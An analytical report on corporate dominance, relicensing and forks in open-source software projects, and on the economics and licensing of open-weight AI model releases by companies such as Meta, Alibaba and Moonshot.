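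By the 2022 measure, over 73% of OpenStack's repositories had a single dominant company at some point. In each version, about a quarter of the participating companies dominated at least one repository, which would be nearly seventy of the 268 companies in the fourteenth version. No single company ran OpenStack, but most of its repositories at some point depended heavily on one company. Counting companies across the whole project would not show this, much as site-wide download figures do not show the concentration among language models.

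The researchers named five patterns of dominance:

- early incubation;
- full-time hosting;
- growing domination;
- occasional domination;
- last remaining.

A company's dominance is no cause for alarm if it starts a project and then makes room for others. But if the company is still there after everyone else has left, the project may be nearing its end. Across the ecosystem, repositories with a dominant company were significantly less likely to survive.

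One of the two main ways dominance could do this damage is crowding out, where volunteers and smaller companies lose interest in a project that seems to belong to somebody else. The 2019 OpenStack study found that projects with a wider variety of companies also had more volunteers. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) lists six studies that report a loss of volunteers and thirteen that report reduced openness, compared with four that report greater visibility for the project. These counts depend partly on what researchers chose to look for.

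A company can also leave a project abruptly by reassigning its whole team at once, whereas individual developers tend to drift away gradually. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) describes the result as a front-loaded burden, because the remaining developers immediately inherit all the extra work, along with code they may not understand.

### How often companies leave, and why

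Companies routinely leave OpenStack. *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) covers eighteen versions and reports that about 12% of the companies in each version had left by the next. OpenStack publishes a version every six months, so at that rate it would lose around 23% of its companies a year. In the later versions, more companies left than joined.

The researchers also asked developers why their companies had left. The reasons concerned the company, the community, individual developers or the project, and the most common were that the company had achieved its goals or had failed to. Companies that contributed more were more likely to stay. Zhang, He and Zhou (2022) write in *Commercial Participation in OpenStack* that a business may pull out all its employees just to avoid spending more on a failing investment. A community can do little about such decisions,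 even if it treats its contributors well.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has lost companies steadily for two decades and is still thriving. In *Who Will Stop Contributing to OSS Projects?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked 1,322 companies that were each involved for at least three months between 2005 and 2023. On average, about 12% stopped contributing each year. At that rate, half of any group would be gone in five and a half years. One in six of the companies that left had once ranked in the top fifth by number of commits.

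The companies that left had usually made fewer and narrower contributions early on, worked less with others, and mostly tidied up existing code instead of adding features or fixing bugs. Qin and colleagues trained a model to predict departures from this early behaviour. Given one company that later left and one that stayed, the model would rank the first as the greater risk about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It performed similarly on OpenStack and on the programming language Rust. Such a model could give maintainers some warning, but it is far from reliable.

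The kernel survives this turnover partly because it has so many contributors. Companies made about 70% of its commits in 2023, but hundreds of companies take part, and when one leaves, the others already have the code and people who know how to change it. Turnover seems dangerous when one company does most of the work on a project.

### Whether dominance causes failure

Valiev and colleagues, however, studied PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and concluded that corporate contributions made projects significantly more likely to last, as Qin and colleagues report. This need not contradict the OpenStack result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Valiev and colleagues asked whether corporate involvement helps. Nearly every OpenStack project has corporate involvement, so the dominance study in effect compared projects that rely on one company with projects that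 draw on several. A small package with one paid maintainer may well outlast a similar package with none, and a large package with five corporate contributors may outlast a similar one with a single corporate contributor.

The harder problem is telling whether one company's dominance causes a project to fail or results from other companies leaving. Suppose five companies contribute equally to a repository, and four of them move to a better alternative over two years. The fifth now makes all the commits, so it dominates by any measure. A year later it leaves too, and the project closes. The records would show dominance followed by failure, although dominance did not cause the failure. The "last remaining" pattern shows that something like this happens in OpenStack. The survey of departing companies is also consistent with this explanation, because firms that leave for reasons of their own raise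 the share of whichever firm stays. A project that only its founder ever needed would also look dominated from the start and might close early for lack of interest.

A convincing test would need a case where a company's dominance changed for some reason other than other firms losing interest. The PyTorch handover comes closer to that than anything in the OpenStack data, and it supports part of the crowding-out argument, since some firms did hold back while Meta was in charge. But PyTorch also shows that a project can thrive under one company's control. Under Meta it overtook TensorFlow to become the field's standard toolkit, and almost 70% of machine-learning papers with published code now use it. Meta's money and engineers presumably helped the project more than its control hurt it.

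I think a company's dominance reliably shows that a project is exposed to losing its funding, but is a much weaker predictor that the project will fail. A dominated project does well as long as its sponsor keeps paying, and we cannot tell from the studies how much of the lower survival rate is due to the dominance itself.

### Contributing to code and contributing to weights

Yue and Nagle expect their findings to apply in broad terms to other open collaborations, especially in AI, where nobody yet knows which business models will last. A large obstacle to applying them to model weights is that outsiders can't contribute to the next version of a company's model the way they could always send code to PyTorch, even when only Meta could accept it.

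A software maintainer can read a commit line by line, test it and merge it, and the change stays in later versions until somebody alters it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusted together, so if a university fine-tunes a model to improve its Swahili, nobody can pick out the weights that hold the improvement and copy them into a model of a different size or design. The sponsor's next generation also usually starts from a new pre-training run. The university can publish its data and methods, but the sponsor decides whether to repeat the work.

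OpenStack had a milder version of this problem. A former leader of the project writes in OpenInfra's *Stewardship, Not Ownership* that it fragmented quietly as people built extensions and optimisations that never made it back into the shared code, and that it rarely split through forks or public quarrels. Maintainers can repair this kind of fragmentation by merging the work later. Changes made in a model's derivatives normally don't return to the original, and the more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen add almost nothing directly to the next Qwen.

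That number also suggests that a sponsor's control has not deterred people from adapting models in ways that take few resources. Most makers of derivatives resemble the app developers in Yue and Nagle's study, who did not respond to the change of control. People who write software to run a particular company's model designs are more like the chip makers. Some already depend on private access. Osborne and colleagues report that Hugging Face works privately with companies such as Meta and Stability AI so that Transformers supports their models on release day.

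Outsiders have more say in the software around models than in the models themselves. The PyTorch Foundation now also hosts vLLM, which runs finished models; DeepSpeed, which makes training more efficient; and Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines. Any company can send improvements to these projects, but doing so does not give it a say in what Alibaba or DeepSeek trains next or whether the result will be public.

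The trade-off in PyTorch would probably be worse for open-weight models. When Meta participated less, chip makers were able to do more, and the project ended up roughly where it had been. If the sponsor of a model family gave outsiders a vote and then lost interest, they could not replace it by contributing code, because someone would have to pay for the next pre-training run. Outsiders might also get less warning. Anyone can see a company's contributions to Linux decline over several months, but a sponsor trains its models in private, so outsiders may not learn that it has stopped releasing them until the next weights fail to appear.

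## Licence changes, restricted releases and the forks that follow

If the sponsor of an open-source project changes the licence, users can copy the last open version and continue developing it themselves. Since 2021 developers have done this with Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis, after their sponsors put later versions under stricter licences. These forks are a useful upper bound on what users could do if the sponsor of a model family left, because software is much easier to continue developing than a set of weights.

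### How a sponsor can change the terms alone

Relicensing changes the licence for a project's later versions, while versions that are already public keep their old terms. A restricted release leaves the licence alone but makes the software harder to get. The sponsor might publish new code months late, for example, or give finished builds only to paying customers. Either step can lead to a hard fork, which diverges from the original and often competes with it. (Programmers add "hard" because on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, a fork can also be a temporary copy in which someone prepares a change for the original.)

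Whoever writes a piece of code normally owns its copyright, so a project with 200 outside contributors can have 200 outside owners. Terraform's old licence, the Mozilla Public License, requires changes to existing files to stay under the same terms, so the sponsor of such a project would need every owner's consent to move it to a stricter licence. A contributor licence agreement removes this obstacle. Before the sponsor takes their code, contributors agree either to transfer the copyright or to let the sponsor release the code on other terms. The sponsor can then change the licence without asking them, while everyone else remains bound by the published one.

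*Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) suggests that organisations worried about this should avoid projects with such agreements. The advice is less useful for software under permissive licences such as BSD, which Redis used, and Apache 2.0, which Elasticsearch used. These licences already let anyone release a version under stricter terms as long as they keep the original notices.

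Sponsors who relicense usually complain about cloud providers, which can sell a hosted version of the software without paying for its development. The database company MongoDB started the current wave in October 2018 with the Server Side Public License, which requires anyone who sells the software as a service to publish the code for the whole service. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects that companies have moved from open-source to stricter licences since then, often under pressure from investors. The investors may not have gained much. Foster cites an analysis of several of these companies by Stephens of RedMonk, which found no evidence that relicensing had affected their financial results.

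### Three relicensings compared

Foster counted commits to the main repository of each original project and each fork, and identified contributors' employers from their profiles, email addresses and other public information. The table covers regular contributors, those with at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the other projects. The row on earlier experience also includes occasional contributors to OpenSearch.

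| | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence change | February 2021 | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Sponsor's share of commits, year before | 92% | 82% | 28% |
| Regular outsiders' share, year before | 1% | 1% | 54% |
| Regular contributors to the fork | 9 in first year | 31 in first year | 29 in first six months |
| People who had worked on the original | 9 | 0 | 18 |

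Elastic's employees wrote almost all of Elasticsearch, which companies use to search documents and logs. Only three regular contributors worked elsewhere. Elastic said that Amazon was profiting from the software without collaborating as open-source norms require, and announced stricter licences under the title "Doubling Down on Open". The change made almost no difference to who wrote the code, and Elastic's staff still made 91% of the commits in the following year.

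Amazon started OpenSearch, a fork of Elasticsearch, in April 2021 so that it could keep selling a similar service. Five of the nine people who had worked on Elasticsearch were Amazon employees, which gave the company a little experience to draw on. Foster singles out two people who later contributed a great deal, one of whom had left Elastic for Amazon a few months before the licence change. In the first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the lines added to the fork. By 2023–24 Amazon had 40 regular contributors and its share had fallen to 63%, but only six regular contributors came from outside the company.

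OpenSearch was also less actively developed than Elasticsearch, the original project. Foster's figures imply about 1,900 commits to OpenSearch's main repository in that later year, compared with about 8,000 to Elasticsearch's. Some of this gap may not reflect a real difference in activity, because both projects also have code in other repositories.

Terraform creates servers and networks from descriptions in text files. HashiCorp's employees wrote nearly all of it, and the two regular outside contributors together made 13 commits in the year before the licence change. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider. When HashiCorp kept the new licence, a group of users started OpenTofu under the Linux Foundation.

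Far fewer organisations wrote code for OpenTofu than had signed the manifesto. The 31 regular contributors came from eleven organisations, one of them a university. Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr, which sell tools for managing Terraform, wrote about 80% of the added lines, and Spacelift alone wrote 55%. OpenTofu has a neutral foundation and its contributors work for several employers, but it would still have some difficulty if Spacelift left.

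Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for speed, had a much broader group of developers. In the year before the change, twelve outsiders from companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson made nearly twice as many commits as six Redis employees. The employees added more lines, though a few very large changes inflated their total. The company had said in a 2018 post that Redis would always remain under the BSD licence.

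Existing contributors started Valkey eight days later, again under the Linux Foundation. None of the twelve outsiders made five or more commits to Redis in the next six months. In that time, Valkey's regular contributors made 441 commits and those at Redis made 154. Before the split, the project had averaged about 290 every six months, so much of the work seems to have moved to the fork. Over Valkey's first year, Foster and Germonprez count more than 50 contributors from over a dozen companies, including more than 20 who had worked on Redis.

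Elastic returned to open source in August 2024 by adding the Affero General Public License as an option, and Amazon transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation the following month. Redis added the same licence in May 2025, a little over a year after its relicensing. In August 2025, HashiCorp still had no open-source edition of Vault, the password and key manager it had relicensed together with Terraform.

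The forks may have led Elastic and Redis to return to open licences, but contributor data cannot show whether they did. Elastic took more than three years to return, and in the meantime its users had to choose between the restrictive terms and the fork. Redis's return did not reunite it with its fork, Valkey, whose developers released version 9.1 in May 2026.

### When the licence stays open and access narrows

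A sponsor can also put pressure on users without changing the licence. Perforce owns Puppet, a tool that keeps large numbers of computers configured in the same way. In November 2024 Perforce announced that it would publish new code to the public repository less often. The public code is still under Apache 2.0 but is several releases behind Perforce's own version. Anyone who wants the current version must accept Perforce's terms and, if they manage more than 25 machines, buy support.

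Puppet had long had a community of consultants who built their services on the free version and competed with the company's own support business. In January 2025 a fork called OpenVox appeared. Foster and Germonprez treat the result as similar to a relicensing, because users faced the same choice between new terms and a fork. (Foster worked at Puppet from 2012 to 2015, as the article discloses.)

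Bitnami supplied container images, which package an application with everything it needs to run. Many organisations used them to run popular applications on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. Broadcom, which acquired Bitnami along with VMware in 2023, announced in August 2025 that users would need a subscription to get images with new versions and security updates.

The source code for the images is still free, so users can build their own, but someone has to rebuild them whenever an application needs a patch. A team that keeps running its last free image will notice no difference at first, but it will be exposed to more published security flaws over time. An old copy loses value in the same way in other cases of hold-up, but here the team loses security as well as features.

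Linkerd is harder to judge. It manages traffic between the parts of a large application and belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a neutral body within the Linux Foundation, but all of its maintainers worked for one company, Buoyant. In February 2024 Buoyant announced that only its customers would get packaged stable builds, though the project would continue to publish source code under an open licence. The foundation's neutrality did little to help other users, because an open licence does not oblige anyone to prepare and test a finished build.

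By October Buoyant reported that the change had doubled its recurring revenue and made it profitable, and that it had used some of the money to hire more maintainers and support staff for the open-source project. This is the company's account of its own decision, but it is quite plausible. Buoyant had not been profitable before, and if it had gone out of business, Linkerd could have lost all its maintainers at once. Users who did not pay lost the convenience of ready-made builds but may have got a better-maintained project in return. They might well have been worse off if Buoyant had kept everything free.

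Linkerd is therefore evidence that one company can restrict a foundation project, and that such restrictions are not always bad for the people they exclude. Foster and Germonprez still recommend foundation projects, but preferably ones whose maintainers work for a variety of organisations. Judging by Linkerd, the variety of employers matters more than the foundation. PyTorch had the same weakness, since only Meta's employees could merge changes nearly two years after its handover.

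### What the forks needed

The founders of the Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis forks all started with the legal right to use, change and redistribute a complete working version of the software, including for profit, but not to use its name. None of them had to negotiate with the sponsor or rebuild missing parts.

The forks also needed people who understood the code, although not necessarily from the start. Foster notes that successful forks in the past, such as LibreOffice (from OpenOffice) and MariaDB (from MySQL), were often led by people already involved in the original. Valkey fits that pattern, but none of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform. They could learn by reading the code, changing it and running the tests, but their lack of experience may have slowed them down. OpenTofu's regular contributors made 540 commits in the first year, a third as many as HashiCorp's employees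 made to Terraform over about the same period.

The third requirement was an employer with a reason to pay for the work, and the sponsors' restrictions partly created that reason. Elastic and Redis wanted to stop cloud providers from selling their software, and HashiCorp wanted to stop companies from building rival products on Terraform. The companies they targeted had the most revenue at stake and could afford to assign programmers to a fork. A restriction that mostly affects small users, like Bitnami's, is less likely to meet well-funded opposition, and Foster and Germonprez describe no fork in that case.

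These conditions come from three cases that Foster chose because they had produced forks, so they are limited evidence of what a lasting fork requires. Among the relicensings since 2018, Foster found only two other forks that developers had kept going, OpenSearch Dashboards and OpenBao, and both came from the same decisions by Elastic and HashiCorp. Most of the roughly 18 relicensed projects therefore have no lasting fork, and nobody has checked whether they lacked one of the three conditions or whether users accepted the new terms. Amazon, for instance, had the money and a motive to fork MongoDB but sells its own compatible database instead.

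The contributor counts also cover only a fork's developers, so they don't show how many users moved to it. A fork can replace the original entirely, as X.Org did in 2004 when developers and companies backed it over XFree86, a graphics system whose licence had changed. In 2024 Foster thought it was too early to say whether any of the newer forks, or the originals, would succeed in the long run.

### Fixing the same flaw twice

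A fork inherits the original's security flaws, and its users are safe only if someone tells its maintainers about flaws that researchers find in the shared code. In 2025, a flaw numbered CVE-2025-49844 affected both Redis and its fork Valkey. Both programs let users run scripts written in Lua. A malicious script could make the program use memory it had already released, which might let an attacker run any code on the server. The attacker had to log in first, but the flaw still received the maximum severity score of 10.

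Researchers at the security company Wiz, working with Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, reported the flaw to Redis. On 3 October 2025, Lakhani (2025) listed the corrected versions of Redis in *Security Advisory* and wrote that the company had already patched its cloud service. Valkey's maintainers released a corrected version, 8.0.6, on the same day. In the fork's release notes for version 8.1.4, copied in NewReleases' *github valkey-io/valkey 8.1.4*, they listed the flaw among four security fixes and told users to upgrade as soon as possible. The timing suggests that somebody had warned Valkey's maintainers in advance.

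Customers of Redis's commercial software may have waited longer for the fix than users of the fork. Lakhani corrected the advisory twice in late October because it had listed some versions as fixed when they were not, and customers who had installed one of those versions had to upgrade again.

In May 2026, Redis and Valkey again responded to shared flaws at about the same time. Lakhani (2026), in *Security advisory*, announced five more flaws. Two involved add-on modules for Redis, and NewReleases' *github valkey-io/valkey 9.1* lists fixes for the other three in Valkey. One of these three was a memory error that also might let an attacker run code. Suckevicz (2026), in *CVE-2026-23479 valkey*, names the corrected Valkey versions, which endoflife.date's *Valkey* dates to 5 and 6 May. Redis had published its advisory on 5 May. The fixes protect only users who install them, and in October the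 Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Redis security advisory (AV26-423)* (2026) relayed reports that attackers were exploiting another of the shared flaws.

OpenBao, the fork of Vault, fared worse. Researchers at the security firm Cyata found a set of flaws in Vault and disclosed them privately in May 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The most serious could let a privileged user run code on the server. HashiCorp's entry in the public database GCVE (2025), dated 1 August, lists the corrected versions of Vault and gives 0.8.0, which long predates the fork, as the first affected version.

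Nobody had told OpenBao's developers, who had to work out for themselves which of the published flaws affected their code. According to the OpenBao (2025) release notes, they released fixes on 7 August, so their users spent six days with publicly known flaws and no patch. HashiCorp's newer licence probably also kept the developers from simply copying the company's fixes. In a self-assessment for OpenSSF, which promotes open-source security, they write that they periodically review HashiCorp's security bulletins for flaws they may have inherited.

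## Why companies release model weights and how they pull back

Elastic and Redis tightened their licences because cloud providers were selling software that the two companies had paid to develop. Companies that publish model weights have the same problem, but their products cost much more to develop. RedMonk reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

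Other companies have kept releasing their model weights, and their reasons matter if each sponsor alone decides whether, when and on what terms to release its next model. A company that profits from every release is unlikely to stop, even if nothing obliges it to continue, but one that profits only under certain conditions may stop when those conditions change.

### What sponsors get in return

Some sponsors give models away to sell something else. Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Nvidia sells chips, and a good free model gives more people a reason to buy them. IBM sells consulting and software to companies that use its Granite models. Alibaba and Google rent out computing power. Anyone can download a Qwen model, but Alibaba charges customers who prefer to have its cloud service run the model for them,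 as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*.

Google and Meta can also pay for models out of advertising revenue. *Meta Sparks A Price War* calls this a structural advantage over laboratories that depend on subscriptions and on fees for API access, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2023 explanation of why Meta would want to give models away. He wanted to build generative AI into every Meta product and did not expect the Llama models to bring in much revenue in the near term.

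Start-ups such as Moonshot spend investors' money to win users and hope to earn it back later. China's government supports open models as part of its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, partly through an investment fund of about $8 billion. RedMonk names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu among the subsidised companies but gives no amounts, so it is hard to tell how much their releases depend on the money.

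This variety gives users some protection, because the motives are unlikely to fail all at once. Moonshot's investors could lose patience while Nvidia still wants to sell chips. But most sponsors would face pressure to pull back if their models became good enough to sell for a lot of money.

### When a release pays

A company that cares only about profit should release a model's weights if:

added sales + value of hiring and outside improvements > lost direct sales + cost of a safe release

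Releasing a model's weights can increase a company's profits from complements such as chips or cloud services. It can also help the company recruit researchers, and outsiders may find flaws in the model or develop methods that the company can use in its next one. But the company loses the profits it would have made as the only seller of access to the model. Releasing the model safely also costs extra because the company has to test and train it for use outside its own servers.

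Suppose these are worth 300, 50, 200 and 20, in millions of dollars. The release is then worth 300 + 50 − 200 − 20 = 130. If the next model is so good that customers would pay twice as much for it, lost sales rise to 400 and releasing it would lose the company 70. With the other numbers fixed, the company should stop releasing once lost sales pass 330, even if its view of openness has not changed.

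It also has options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. The table continues the example with more invented numbers. Keeping the model entirely closed would score 0.

| Option for the stronger model | Added sales | Hiring and improvements | Licence income | Lost sales | Safe release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 300 | 50 | 0 | 400 | 20 | −70 |
| Release after six months | 240 | 40 | 0 | 200 | 20 | 60 |
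| Release at once but charge large hosts | 300 | 50 | 90 | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Release only a smaller version | 150 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 130 |

The charge for hosts assumes that other companies earn 300 from running the model and pay 30% of that. With different numbers, another option would be better, and outsiders can't see the real numbers. But a sponsor whose models become more valuable has good reason to try one of these partial measures before it stops releasing weights altogether. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot have between them used all three.

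### What economists have found

Habibi compared major language models with the best open model available when each came out. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model's weights when it led the best open model by ten points on a 100-point benchmark. The inequality predicts this, since customers will pay more for a model that has no free equivalent. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to release a model than other businesses, which also makes sense if they have more complements to sell.

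In Habibi's theoretical model, medium-sized companies are the most likely to release weights. A company with few products that use language models gains little from faster progress and would rather have the revenue now. A company that owns nearly all such products has so many resources that outside help makes little difference to it. Habibi also found that language model researchers became more active after Meta's first LLaMA release, so the outside improvements in the inequality are probably real, although the additional research did not necessarily help Meta.

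Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure the benefits of openness directly. They studied 95 models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI offered between July 2023 and October 2025, measuring adoption by the number of derivatives on Hugging Face. They estimate that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs, and conclude that sponsors mainly expect to gain later, when outsiders' work improves the next generation of models. Only Alibaba showed a clear short-run payoff, which fits a company that sells cloud services.

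These estimates are shaky. Every model in the sample had public weights, so the differences in openness concern licences, data and documentation, and the results don't directly show why a company would release weights at all. Jamison and Yu also had no data on the costs of openness, so they inferred them by assuming that each company had chosen the level of openness that suited it best. They set the short-run payoff per adopter at 2.5 for this calculation, but their next step estimated it at 0.03. Repeating the calculation with the new figure gave unstable results.

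Jamison and Yu's data on adoption are more useful. Greater openness went with more derivatives for weak models but not for the strongest ones. They estimate that the benefit disappears at a quality score of about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best model in their sample scored 0.575. They suggest that strong models are too large for most people to run themselves, so the freedom to download them is worth less. If so, as models improve, a company gains less from releasing them and loses more sales by doing so.

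Xu and colleagues add lock-in to the theory. In their model, a developer serves a customer who builds a product on its model, and a rival later offers an alternative. The customer learns how to get the best out of the first model by using it. Public tools and information make adaptation cheaper, but they also make it easier to switch to the rival. What the developer does depends on how much the customer has learned that would be useless elsewhere:

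- If it is little, the developer opens up fully, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave.
- If it is more, the developer holds information back to make leaving harder.
- If it is a great deal, the developer cuts the fee and opens up again, though not completely, because experience now does most of the work of keeping the customer.

A generous sponsor may therefore be one whose users are already locked in. No data support this theory yet. Its assumption of a licence fee used to be odd for open weights, but became more realistic in 2026, when several sponsors began to demand agreements with companies that host their models. Law can also affect a sponsor's decision. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyses how a developer's choice responds to a legal threshold for openness and the penalty attached to it.

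### Seven ways to pull back

A sponsor can reduce what it releases in at least seven ways:

- **No successor.** The old weights stay public, but no new ones follow.
- **Delay.** The company sells access to a model for weeks or months before it publishes the weights.
- **Closed flagship.** It publishes small models and keeps the best one.
- **Narrower licence.** Anyone can still download the model, but fewer people may use it freely.
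- **Regional exclusion.** The terms shut out users in particular countries.
- **Deletion.** The company removes files that it had already published.
- **Loss of the team.** The people who built the models leave or move to other work.

Of the seven ways of pulling back, only deletion targets models that are already public, and it is the least effective because other people's copies remain. The other six affect the next model. Losing a team may be the hardest for outsiders to recognise, since the policy can stay the same while the company becomes less able to carry it out.

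Until a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders also cannot tell a long delay from a permanent closure. RedMonk writes that early delays were mostly for safety reviews, but that commercial reasons are now much more likely. It reports that Chinese companies typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American companies have often taken a hundred days or more, if they published at all. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026).

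Waiting eleven days for the weights barely inconveniences users, but a hundred days is a long time in a market where, according to OpenRouter's figures, a new model can take a quarter of the leading open models' usage within a month. By the time users get the weights, the sponsor may be selling a better model.

### Meta from Llama to Muse

In early 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to people who applied for access. Somebody leaked the weights on 3 March. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), but on 18 July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. Over the next year Llama became the most popular base for new language-model derivatives.

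Meta's releases slowed as its models grew. RedMonk counts no delay for Llama 2 and a 96-day delay for Llama 3.1. Meta never published the weights of Behemoth, the largest planned Llama 4 model. The smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, drew criticism, including allegations that Meta had trained them on benchmark answers.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer. *Life After Llama* recounts that Meta then offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta released the new group's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without public weights. The Decoder quotes Meta describing the model as the product of a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work. The leadership change preceded the new policy but may not have caused it, since Meta had also not released Behemoth's weights.

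The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta described Muse Spark as "not suitable for open sourcing" but said it hoped to open later versions. In 2024, Meta had explained its openness by saying that selling access to models was not its business model (quoted in Jamison and Yu). But it offered Muse Spark through an API as well as its own apps, and when it released version 1.1 at a low price, Zuckerberg attacked other laboratories for their "very high margins". Once Meta was selling access, publishing the same weights would have lost it customers.

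Four months after the closure, Meta changed course again. In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and promised to publish the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes an essay of more than 6,000 words in which Zuckerberg contrasted Meta's philosophy with that of OpenAI and Anthropic. Constellation Research said the timing was good because many businesses wanted to run models on their own machines for privacy and control over their data.

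Meta released the promised weights on 15 October, about nine weeks later, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same version. By then Meta had released version 1.3. A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, it had also launched Muse Wonder, a much stronger model, without releasing the weights. Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for withholding them, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

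In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says the release reflects its belief that people should be free to run advanced models anywhere, "including at home". The model has 816 billion parameters and needs two high-end Macs with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta also describes open weights as a way to spread safety work through the field, and mentions extra safety training for this version.

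The licence is stricter than the one for Glimmer. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists four main conditions:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence to deploy the model.
- Users must accept a policy on permitted uses.
- The terms also cover derivatives and the text that the model produces, so nobody can be sure whether they may use that text to train other models.

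Companies may use the model for internal research and applications, but the revenue condition affects far more companies than Llama 3's threshold of 700 million monthly users did. On Lambert's reading, a retailer with $250 million in annual sales could need Meta's permission to put Muse Spark Open in a product, even if only a few thousand people used that product.

Lambert expects many companies to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, since nobody has tested such terms in court and almost no one has followed similar rules about displaying a model's name. The licence would then be less of an obstacle in practice, but a company that had built on the model would be exposed if Meta later decided to enforce the terms, which is the kind of risk hold-up theory describes.

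Meta's choice of which model to release fits Habibi's finding. Muse Spark Open was weaker than Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, whose weights were already public, so Meta could have charged little extra for it by keeping its weights private. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder with the best models from OpenAI and Google, and no open model was that good.

### Alibaba's split licences and closed flagship

Alibaba at first kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed, then published it in two sizes under different terms. The 27-billion-parameter version has an Apache 2.0 licence, while the full 2.4-trillion-parameter model has a licence that restricts commercial use. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese comparison of recent licences, explains the split as a way to attract users with the small models and limit competition over the large one. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it matches Alibaba's interests as a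 cloud provider. Developers who learn to use a small Qwen model may later pay Alibaba to run a bigger one, but a rival cloud that hosts the full model takes those customers.

On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, also with 2.4 trillion parameters, and published no weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. But Qwen 3.8-Max also started out closed, so Alibaba could be delaying the weights again.

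The quality lead that Habibi describes does not explain this case very well. Alibaba announced that Qwen4-Max had beaten Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, but the published results were mixed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Evidently a company can prefer to sell access even when a strong open alternative exists, perhaps because it has a cloud service and millions of existing users to sell to.

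Users who only send prompts may hardly notice the closure. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, while Moonshot itself charges roughly $3 and $15 for Kimi K3. The closure hurts people who need the weights, for example to fine-tune the model on confidential records or examine how it works inside. Closed weights also let Alibaba raise the price later without competition from other hosts of the same model.

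### Moonshot's charge for large hosts

Moonshot has kept publishing its best models but has narrowed the terms. Like the permissive MIT licence, its licence for Kimi K3 lets people use, change and sell the model. But a company that sells access to models must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any twelve consecutive months. Purely internal use is exempt.

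The threshold depends on the size of the whole company, even if little of its revenue comes from K3. In 虎嗅网's example, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from hosting models can host K3 without an agreement. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue may need one before serving any K3 customers. This rule directly addresses the complaint behind the software relicensings.

In August 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Slashdot's summary of a Reuters report. *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, adds that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the three companies' revenue from the model. The talks were at an early stage and had not settled how to divide the money, who would get the usage data or how to check the number of tokens sold. An investor quoted in the article thought 30% was probably an opening position.

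A given percentage could yield very different sums depending on whether it applies to revenue or to what is left after the host's computing costs. If a customer spends $100 on K3 and those costs are $60, a 30% share would give Moonshot $30 in the first case but only $12 in the second. The cloud companies can turn down a deal because they have other models to offer and also earn money from storage and databases. Moonshot's best argument is that customers want K3 in particular.

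腾讯科技 reports in *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* that smaller hosts had already accepted similar deals. At least ten companies offered K3, and most charged about the same as Moonshot. Hosts of open-weight models normally charge different prices because their costs differ, but nothing proves that Moonshot set these companies' prices.

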